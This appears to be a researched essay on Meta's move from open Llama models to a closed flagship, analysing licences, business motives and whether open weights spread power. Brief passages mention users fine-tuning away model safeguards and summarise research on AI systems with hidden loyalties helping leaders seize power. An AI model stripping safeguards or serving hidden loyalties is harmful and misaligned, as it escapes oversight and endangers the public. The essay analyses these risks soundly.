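# Meta's turn from open AI models to closed "personal superintelligence", and its partial return

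## Background: open weights, Meta's business and four explanations to test

In 2023 Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began giving away its Llama AI models for anyone to download. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that free release would keep power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies, making the case most fully in a July 2024 letter. In April 2026, after a costly rebuilding of its AI research, Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. Since August 2026 Meta has again opened some models but kept its strongest ones closed.

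### Weights, and what their holder can do

A large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, turns an input into an output through calculations that use billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's software feeds the model a great many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which anyone who has them can copy.

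A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights but lets the public use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the developer's computers and get outputs back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence. At first, Muse Spark was more restricted than the closed models of Meta's rivals. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that it ran in Meta's own products and that only selected partners could use it through an API, while Meta's rivals sold access to their proprietary models.

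In a 2024 report, the NTIA, a US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, described what people can do with a model once its developer releases the weights. They can run it on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential data to the developer. They can also alter it. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, can teach a model a language that its first training neglected. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run. Both take far less computing power and skill than training a model from scratch. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune models through the API, but on the developer's computers and terms.

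Anyone who has the weights can also keep the model for good. A developer who regrets a release can take the weights off Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed to be outside any one party's control. But if an API supplier raises the price, changes the model or closes a customer's account, whatever the customer built on the model changes or stops too.

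The worries about open release come from the same facts. A malicious user can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards and share the result, and the developer can neither see nor moderate this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall weights after release. Hardware also limits the holder's freedom. The largest models generally need data-centre hardware, so a small firm with the weights of such a model no longer depends on the developer but probably depends on a cloud company.

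Choosing open weights used to mean accepting a much weaker model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by early 2026 the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months. A developer that releases a strong model's weights today therefore gives away something close to what other firms sell.

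### Open weights and open source

Meta's open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, though Meta has usually called them that. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2025), it requires an open-source AI system to come with the complete code for training and running it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The developer need not release all the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

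Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. A handful passed, including Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-2 did not. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative attributed the failures to missing components, legal terms that conflict with open-source principles, or both. It added that the results were not certifications.

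Someone with the weights of a Llama model can run and change the finished product, but cannot rebuild it or check closely what went into it, and the licence may forbid some uses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ties the benefits of openness to whether the developer shares training data, code and documentation along with the weights. A developer can also choose a step between open and closed, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers or releasing parts of a system over months while watching for trouble. Any judgement of Meta's openness should therefore consider which model it opened, how long after launch, and on what terms.

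### Where Meta's money comes from

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) puts advertising at $63.06 billion of it, or about 97.6%. The remaining $1.5 billion came from everything else the company does, including headsets, smart glasses and any fees from AI.

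By contrast, a firm that makes its money by selling access to models can lose revenue if it releases the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without paying its maker, and a cloud company can host it and charge less than the maker does. According to Fortune (2025), most leading laboratories keep their models private because rivals could otherwise copy, fine-tune or commoditise the core technology. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way releasing a model would for closed providers.

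Better models still help Meta sell advertising. Meta uses them to choose what people see, which keeps people in its apps, and to match adverts to viewers. In the third quarter it showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. The company credited AI with part of this but did not say how much. It also sells advertisers an automated service, Advantage+, that picks a campaign's audience, placement and budget. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for advertisers, revenue through that service was running at more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026. Meta can earn this money without charging anyone for a model. If outsiders improve a free Llama, Meta can use the improvements in its own apps.

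Two things have since made that arrangement less comfortable, the first of which is cost. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported capital expenditure (spending on data centres and other lasting equipment) of $34.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The forecast for the whole of 2026 was $135 billion to $145 billion. Free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Operating profit also fell, but it is a poorer guide to the burden of AI because about $9.9 billion of the quarter's expenses came from a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health.

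The other is that Meta has begun to look for income from the models themselves. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg on "entirely new enterprise opportunities" from AI. In October the company listed shopping fees and subscriptions as possible sources of income from Muse, its new personal agent, but gave no revenue figure. If that income becomes large, free weights would compete with something Meta sells, and Zuckerberg's 2024 remark would no longer hold.

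### Four explanations of Meta's conduct

Several motives could explain why Meta opened its models, closed the best one and then opened some again. This section sets out four separately because each would lead Meta to behave differently under pressure. They are largely explanations of Zuckerberg's choices, since he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

**Principle.** Meta's leaders may sincerely believe their stated view that wide access keeps anyone from holding too much power over AI. People with no stake in Meta take the idea seriously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts the diffusion of power among the main benefits of open weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep them closed. On this view, the strongest model is the most important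 one to release, because a weak model gives little power to whoever controls it. A sincere believer could still withhold a model if they feared a freely available weapon more than concentrated power. But such exceptions should be few, Meta should explain them, and they should not repeatedly coincide with cases where release would cost Meta money.

**Commercial strategy.** Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with flights and hotels. If AI models complement Meta's apps and adverts, Meta gains when models are cheap, and it can help make them cheap by giving some away. The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, wrote in August 2026 that Zuckerberg presents openness as a philosophy, but that it may also make more business sense for Meta than for its rivals. The strategy stops making sense once people pay for the model, or for an agent that runs on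 it, because the model is then the product and Meta has a reason to keep it closed.

**Safety.** Meta may withhold a model because it can't undo a release and users can remove the safeguards. The NTIA and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both assess marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that trails the field usually adds little, since people who want to misuse one can find its equal elsewhere, but a leading model may add a lot. So a company that cares only about safety should grow more cautious as it catches up, regardless of its finances. It should also withhold models that test as dangerous and open those that test as safe, even expensive ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, found significant disparities in safety practices between developers, so outsiders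 have no single standard for judging a company's test results.

**Competitive position.** This explanation depends on Meta's rank among AI laboratories. A laboratory that is behind has no lead to protect, and by giving its work away it can push down the leaders' prices and win over developers who would otherwise build on a rival's model. Once it catches up, it has something worth keeping secret. Regulation matters too. The news agency AFP, in TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), judged that flexible American regulation of open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta also competes with companies that release open models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If their models are better, a free model from Meta attracts few developers, and being behind becomes a weaker reason to release one.

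Taken neat, the four motives imply the following conduct.

| Explanation | Openness becomes costly | Meta's models fall behind | Meta's models catch up | A model tests as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Keeps releasing and bears the cost | Keeps releasing | Releases the strongest model above all | Withholds that model at most, explains why, releases the others |
| Commercial strategy | Stops where the cost exceeds the gain to its other business | Releases, as it has few model sales to lose | Closes what it can charge for, opens what still serves as a complement | Withholds if lawsuits or lost reputation would cost more than release earns |
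| Safety | Makes no change on that account | Releases, as equal models are already available | Tests harder and releases only what passes | Withholds and publishes the findings |
| Competitive position | Pays as long as release wins ground from rivals | Releases, unless other open models are better | Closes its best model | Follows what rivals do |

Much of what Meta might do fits more than one explanation. While its models trail and it gives up little by releasing them, all four motives favor release, so openness is then weak evidence for any of them. Meta's choices once it catches up are more revealing. Principle then calls for opening the best model, while commercial strategy and competitive position both give reasons to close it. Safety could favor either choice, depending on test results.

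If Meta does close a model at that point, other facts are needed to tell the remaining motives apart. The safety explanation depends on whether the tests found a danger and whether Meta gave that danger as its reason. Commerce and rank are harder to distinguish, because a model good enough to sell is usually also worth keeping from rivals. The clearest case would be a model that matches its rivals but earns Meta nothing beyond what it adds through better adverts. Meta could still give that model away if it cared only about income, but not if it was protecting its rank.

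Motives can also be mixed. A company can sincerely believe in spreading power but be willing to give up only so much business for it, so it is useful to find out how much. Releasing an older model openly while keeping the newest closed might reflect that kind of limited commitment, or it might just be a sales policy. The length of the delay helps to distinguish them. Opening a model that people still want spreads more power, and costs Meta more, than opening one that rivals have already overtaken.

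For all these purposes, Meta's actions are better evidence than its statements. A company can easily publish an argument for openness whether it believes the argument or is using it strategically, and one lobbying over the regulation of open models has every reason to present its interest as the public's. Actions are imperfect evidence too, because outsiders rarely see a company's internal tests or the releases it considered and dropped. Statements become useful when they are specific enough that the company could fail to keep them. In April 2026 Meta said that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark, which was not a commitment. By August, it planned to release the weights of a named model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026), and anyone could check whether it did.

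## 2023 to 2024: the case Meta made for open models

### From a leaked research model to Llama 3.1

Meta released the first Llama only to researchers. Its February announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), presented four models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, licensed for non-commercial research. Researchers had to apply, and Meta said it granted access case by case to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. A model that small needs much less hardware, so people outside the large companies could run it if they could get a copy.

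By early March the weights had leaked, and members of the message board 4chan claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* carried Meta's reply, which did not deny the leak and defended the company's policy of sharing models with researchers. Developers soon built chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna on LLaMA, and others rewrote its code so that it ran on a laptop. In June 2023 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Meta's own copies needed far less computing power because of this work. Meta had therefore seen how outside developers' work could benefit it before it released any Llama model for commercial use.

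It did so that July with Llama 2, which was free for research and business use, as Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. In April 2024 Meta released two Llama 3 models. Zuckerberg described the smaller one as nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2 model. Llama 3.1 came out on 23 July 2024 and included a model with 405 billion weights, by far the largest Llama at that point.

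Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the download page for the smallest model in that release, reports that training the largest took 30.84 million chip-hours on top-end Nvidia chips. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $62 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Fortune (2024) reported that the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks.

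A popular explanation of Meta's openness is that the company had come late to AI and was using a free model to break open the field. AFP, in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), attributed this view to doubters. Lateness explains Llama 2 well enough, but it explains Llama 3.1 less well, because by then Meta had roughly drawn level and still gave away its best model. Still, Meta was not in the lead, and it had almost no income from models to protect.

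### What the licence held back

An unusual condition in Llama 2's licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse as it pleased. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, pointed out that this seemed to cover rivals such as Snapchat, which had 750 million users; TikTok, which forecasters expected to reach 834 million that year; and WeChat, which had passed 700 million in 2016. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told her that Meta wanted people to use the model widely but did not want to help its competitors.

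Zuckerberg later gave a different reason for the limit. He said it was meant for cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which might otherwise resell Llama without sharing the revenue, and that Meta did not want to stop them from using it. By April 2024, Meta had deals with nearly all of the large cloud companies.

The wording of the clause fits both accounts imperfectly. The limit depends on how many users a company has, not on whether it resells access. A social network with more than 700 million users would need permission to use Llama even if only for its own chatbot, while a small cloud company could resell access without asking. If Meta had been concerned only with revenue from resale, it could have written a clause about resale. The limit also applies only to the number of users in the month before each version is released, so a start-up that passes 700 million a year later keeps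 its rights to that version and needs permission only for the next.

The clause affected very few firms, all of them already enormous. Meta is itself one of those companies, and it alone decided which of the others could have the model. This weakens a possible defense of the clause, that it limits concentrated power by denying a free model to the companies that least need one.

Another restriction in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences affected many more people. It barred anyone from using the models or their output to improve a language model outside the Llama family. This ruled out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers to get much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, records that Meta deleted the ban in July 2024, which allowed rival laboratories to train their own models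 on Llama 3.1's output. Meta's download page for Llama 3.1 also listed distillation among the intended uses.

In return for dropping the ban, Meta required anyone who distributed a model improved with Llama to begin its name with "Llama", and required products containing Llama to display the words "Built with Llama". The change was still a real concession, and it is some of the better evidence from this period that Meta was willing to help other AI developers and not only their customers.

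The licence also required users to follow Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which banned crimes such as fraud and creating malware, as well as some lawful activities, including military work and espionage. It also barred users from operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery where this put people at risk of injury, and from passing off the model's output as human. The list for Llama 3.1 was much the same. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invited organisations with a forbidden use in mind to write in, and promised to consider each request.

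Meta had little means of enforcing any of this, and asked the public to report violations by email. It could end the licence of a user who broke the terms and require them to delete the model, which a company with lawyers would probably do but a criminal would not. Meta could also end the licence of anyone who sued it claiming that Llama infringed their intellectual property.

A business that built on Llama therefore still depended partly on Meta, though much less than a closed model's customer depended on its supplier. It also could not check what data the model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, found no documentation of Llama 3.1's training data.

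### The July 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published his letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He began with the operating system Unix. The large computer makers once each sold their own closed version of it. Linux, a free alternative, started out behind but eventually became the standard because anyone could modify it and it cost less. He expected AI to develop the same way, and he argued in the rest of the letter that this would be good for developers, Meta and the world.

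In his letter, Zuckerberg argued that developers who hold a model's weights can train it further, distill it, keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier. He also said they could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the letter's strongest claims, because nearly all of them follow from having the weights and would be true whatever Meta's motives.

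His remaining argument to developers was that Llama would be a safe long-term choice because it would become the standard. That depends entirely on Meta, since a business that adopts a standard expects new versions. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, Zuckerberg wrote that Llama had to be open "generation after generation" to become the standard. He also predicted that the following year's models would be among the best in the industry.

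Zuckerberg's main example of the risk to Meta was Apple. Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple or Google controls, and he complained about Apple's fees, its rules and the features it had stopped Meta from launching. He had told an interviewer in April that the blocked features upset him more than the money. He argued that if a few companies controlled the best models, they could treat Meta the same way.

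Meta could have avoided depending on a closed supplier by training Llama and keeping it to itself, but Zuckerberg argued that a model with only one user falls behind. Other people write tools that make a popular model easier to use, and chip makers tune their hardware to run it, but nobody does this for a model they can't get. Releasing Llama was supposed to protect Meta's independence by keeping the model competitive. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because Meta also had thousands of engineers who could do some of the same work.

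Zuckerberg gave two reasons why Meta would lose little by giving its models away. Competition was so close that any single model gave only a small, temporary advantage, and Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not depend on selling access to models. Both reasons were plausible in July 2024, but they depended on market conditions at the time, and either could stop being true even if Zuckerberg's beliefs stayed the same.

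Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". One reason he gave in his letter was to ensure "that power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). He also thought openness would make AI safer, because more people can examine an open model and so should find its faults sooner, as they have with open software.

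Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had models of about the same generation, governments and large companies could use theirs to stop small attackers from misusing AI, because they have far more computing power than a lone criminal. He also opposed closing American models to keep them from China. He thought Chinese spies could probably steal the weights anyway, and that closing the models would mainly deprive universities, small firms and friendly countries of them.

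Zuckerberg's argument about misuse is in some tension with his argument about power. Wide release gives everybody the same weights, but he expected large institutions to stay safe because they could run more copies, and run them faster. By his own reasoning, open weights would leave much power where it already was. They would prevent the narrower danger of one company holding a model that nobody else could match, though scholars have since examined whether they prevent even that.

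The safety argument also depends on defenders being able to use a new model at least as quickly as attackers. This is reasonable for software, where a bank that learns of a flaw can install a fix. In April, Zuckerberg had illustrated the point by imagining a hacker who travels back a year or two in time, knowing every security hole found since. He said the remedy was for everyone to upgrade together. When his interviewer asked whether biological weapons worked the same way, Zuckerberg conceded that he didn't know whether everything did, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training.

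### Why giving a model away could pay

Zuckerberg had made the business case to investors earlier, during Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), when he described a long-standing strategy to "build and open source general infrastructure while keeping our specific product implementations proprietary". Meta treated Llama as infrastructure but kept the code for products such as Instagram and WhatsApp secret. Almost all of its revenue came from adverts in those products.

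The logic is roughly that of complements. Once a good model's weights are free, any cloud company with suitable hardware can offer it. Because these companies all offer the same model, they compete mainly on price, which falls towards the cost of running it. Sellers of closed models must then charge less or stay clearly better. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Robison in 2023 that Llama 2 would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price.

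Cheap models help Meta because other people use them to make Meta's apps more valuable. A shop that can afford an AI agent may use it to answer customers on WhatsApp at any hour, and a musician may use one to talk to fans on Instagram. Meta can charge the shop for messaging and show adverts to the fans.

Meta also expected to save money on its own computing. It had done this before by publishing its server and data centre designs through the Open Compute Project. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and prices fell. Zuckerberg said this had saved Meta billions of dollars. He hoped outsiders would also find cheaper ways to run Llama. Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, so a 10% saving would be worth at least $10 billion.

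Zuckerberg told investors about other benefits that are harder to put a dollar value on. If developers everywhere built on Llama, he said, Meta could more easily fit their inventions into its products. He said openness also helped with hiring, since researchers like others to see and use their work.

Some evidence suggests that developers adopted Llama. In 2024 Meta reported more than 20 million downloads from Hugging Face in a single month, and a tenfold rise in use between January and July at some of its largest cloud partners. However, the download figure does not count individual users, and neither figure measures what Meta gained. Meta did not publish an estimate of how much it saved from outside work on Llama.

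### When release stops paying

These considerations can be put into a simple rule. Releasing a model pays Meta as long as

S + E > F + L

where S is what outsiders' improvements save Meta in running costs, and E is the value of the wider ecosystem, such as better tools and easier hiring. F is the income that Meta forgoes by not selling the model, and L is the value of the lead that it hands to rivals. Each term covers only the difference that the release makes. A saving that Meta would have achieved alone, or picked up from work on somebody else's open model, does not belong in S.

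The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. In the starting case, Meta spends $10 billion running a model over its useful life, and outsiders' work cuts this by 10%.

| Illustrative case, in billions of dollars | S | E | F | L | Net gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: few sales, no real lead | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1.0 |
| Customers begin to pay for the model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
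| The model takes a clear lead over rivals | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Others release open models that are as good | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Customers pay, but running costs are five times higher | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | +2.2 |

With the other terms at their starting values, Meta should close the model once forgone sales pass $1.2 billion, or once the lead is worth more than $1.3 billion. Either change would be enough even if no one at Meta thought differently about power. Equally good open models from other companies have a weaker effect because they reduce both what Meta loses by releasing Llama and the benefit of releasing it, since developers have less reason to improve it.

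The last row shows that higher spending doesn't by itself favor keeping models closed, because a company that spends more on running its models gains more from a 10% saving. The rule leaves out training costs, since Meta has already paid them when it decides whether to publish the weights. High training costs still matter indirectly. They lead shareholders to ask for income from the model, which makes F more attractive.

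On this view, Meta used the licence to keep the right-hand side small. The 700-million-user clause let Meta claim a share of what the largest cloud companies earned from Llama, and it stopped the largest social networks from using Llama for free. The ban on using Llama to improve other models also reduced L. When Meta lifted that ban in July 2024, it accepted a somewhat greater risk of helping its rivals in exchange for wider use.

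The rule leaves out harm to other people, except where the harm would cost Meta money through lawsuits or regulation. It also leaves out conviction, which would add to the left-hand side and keep Meta releasing models for a while after the sum turned negative. The sum was almost certainly positive for Meta in 2024, so its releases then are not evidence of how much of a loss, if any, it would have accepted.

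### What Zuckerberg declined to promise

As early as his June 2023 conversation with Fridman, Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to reconsider its open-model policy if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. He thought existing models were too limited for the question to arise yet.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta aimed to build general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across all fields, and to "open source it responsibly" (Nover, *Why Meta opened up*). He was more guarded in an interview that month, saying that Meta would lean towards open source for as long as this made sense and was safe (Beebom, *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI*). He added that "you don’t want to be locked into doing something because you said you would".

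Zuckerberg gave the fullest account three months later in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who questioned him at length about the dangers of open models. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do", he said. He was inclined to think that openness would be good for the community and for Meta. But if a model showed some "qualitative change" in its abilities and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible, the company would keep it closed.

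Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract, and that the test was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behavior rather than which behavior appeared. Patel objected that anyone with the weights could train the mitigations away. Zuckerberg agreed that some people would try, but said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else's.

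Patel later asked whether Meta would still release a model that had cost $10 billion and that tests had shown to be completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah", Zuckerberg replied. He added that if the model became more of the product itself, release would be "a trickier economic calculation", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think the industry had reached that point. This reason to hesitate is close to the second row of the table, and he gave it two years before Meta closed its flagship.

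But Zuckerberg also complained in the interview that investors could not understand why Meta would open its models, and that they assumed openness was only a pause between periods of secrecy. He compared them to the Romans who, before the emperor Augustus, thought of peace as a short rest between wars. He plainly wanted listeners to believe that Meta meant to stay open, and he may well have believed it himself.

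The July letter largely omitted these conditions. Zuckerberg described the tests that Meta ran before a release, but he did not warn developers that Meta might keep a later model closed if the finances changed. Patel had pressed him with hypothetical cases, whereas the letter was partly an advertisement for Llama, and that may explain the difference.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. Nolan compared this statement with the 2024 letter and noted that Zuckerberg had left himself some "wiggle room" in an earlier podcast. That room was considerable, because he had refused on the record to promise that Meta would open every model. His refusal weakens any accusation that Meta broke such a promise.

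A narrower criticism, and a harder one to answer, is that if open source is necessary for a good future, a company can't treat it as optional whenever it stops being profitable. Zuckerberg could reply that the world needs some strong open models but that they don't all have to come from Meta. That would be consistent, but closing a Llama model would then be acceptable only if others were supplying open models of similar strength, a condition he did not state in 2024.

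Zuckerberg's safety condition was also too vague to check. Patel wanted Meta to specify in advance which findings would stop a release, as some other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was concentrating on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. He did not name any ability that would lead Meta to withhold a model. Developers who had heard the interview when they chose Llama that summer could see that Meta might one day close it, but they could not tell how soon.

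## Do openly released models spread power? The arguments and the evidence

Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power could be right even if his motives were entirely commercial, and wrong even if he believed every word of it. He didn't set it out step by step in the July 2024 letter, but anyone who wants to conclude from it that companies should release the weights of strong models needs roughly these premises:

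1. Without open releases, a few companies or governments would control the most capable AI, which would give them dangerous power over everyone else.
2. People who hold a model's weights have power that customers of a closed model lack.
3. Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed ones for that power to matter.
4. Enough people outside the largest companies have the computing power to use them.
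5. Developers will keep releasing new ones.
6. Release does less harm than the concentration it prevents.

Each premise can be partly true. For example, if open models are useful but somewhat weak, the argument still supports releasing them, though the benefit is smaller.

### Premise 1: without open releases, a few would control the best AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed recent case for this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink. The cost of developing a leading model rises about 2.5-fold each year, so fewer organisations can afford it. The first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the leading projects to keep them secure. A chief executive or senior official could then have sole use of superhuman help with weapons, hacking and political strategy, perhaps enough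 to seize a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that if everyone had such help, rival groups could still keep each other in check.

Davidson and colleagues also report evidence against concentration. A dataset of the most expensive models contains work from only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but from more than twenty since. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, so poorer developers can often match a leading model one or two years later. They thought these trends were weaker than the ones towards concentration. By late 2026 followers were catching up within months, but open releases may be part of the reason, so we can't infer how quickly they would catch up without them.

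Open weights also address only part of the danger. Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone, and about systems with hidden loyalties. Giving the public a good model wouldn't disarm such an army, but it might help outside auditors find hidden loyalties, which they could miss if their AI tools were much weaker than the developer's.

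### Premise 2: holding the weights gives people power

An open release could spread four things: use of a model, possession of it, the ability to alter it and the ability to build the next one.

| What could spread | Closed model | Open weights | What people still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: getting work out of the model | Yes, while the developer allows it | Yes | Hardware, or a company that hosts the model |
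| Possession: a copy that nobody can withdraw | No | Yes | Hardware |
| Alteration: changing how the model behaves | A little, on the developer's terms | Yes, within the licence | Data and skill |
| Building the next model | Hardly | A little, for example through distillation | Training data, code, researchers and much more computing power |

Many people already use AI through closed products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products. Few of them could run a large model themselves. If power over AI meant only being able to ask a good model for help, OpenAI would have a better claim than Meta to have spread it.

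Having a copy of a model also makes users independent of its supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis. The model is on the phone, so it works without a signal and nobody can cut the farmers off by closing an account.

The power to alter a model matters most to people its developer has little reason to serve. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that open weights also distribute the power to decide what a model may do. A closed developer makes that decision for every customer. Anyone who has the weights and disagrees can retrain the model, whether they are a newspaper, a government or a criminal.

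Releasing the weights does much less to help people build the next model. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code, which others could use to repeat the work. Such full releases are unusual. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

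The critics' case is strongest here. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, Whittaker and Myers West examined what developers need to make and run AI, including data, labor, software and computing power. They found that outsiders can inspect, reuse and extend the most open systems, but that few besides large companies have the resources to build a model from scratch or run one at scale. Their later *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, concluded that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI.

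They also argue that a company can gain power by giving things away. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that developers around the world use to build AI models. PyTorch brings Meta recruits and work from outside developers, much as Zuckerberg hoped Llama would. A company with billions of users can also put an outsider's improvement in front of more people than the outsider could reach.

This criticism is right about building models, and it refutes any claim that releasing weights puts the public on an equal footing with Meta. But it mostly doesn't apply to possessing and altering models. A bank that could never train a large model still benefits if no supplier can switch off the one it uses. Premise 2 therefore holds, as long as the power in question is independence from a supplier and not the ability to replace it.

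### Premise 3: open models are close enough to the best

Most researchers measure the gap as the time since the best closed model was as capable as the best open one is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured it using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

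This method favors open models. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the open model's score. By this measure the largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out, so Meta was giving away a model close to the frontier in 2024. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

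Tests of particular abilities mostly find larger gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking skill on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the longer attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

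| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka | Another combined index, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months; about 6 for the best American model |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models released up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
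| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The true gap is probably larger than the combined indexes suggest. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch thinks open developers do more of this. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and suggested that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to giving a single figure for the gap, because it hides which abilities open models have and lack.

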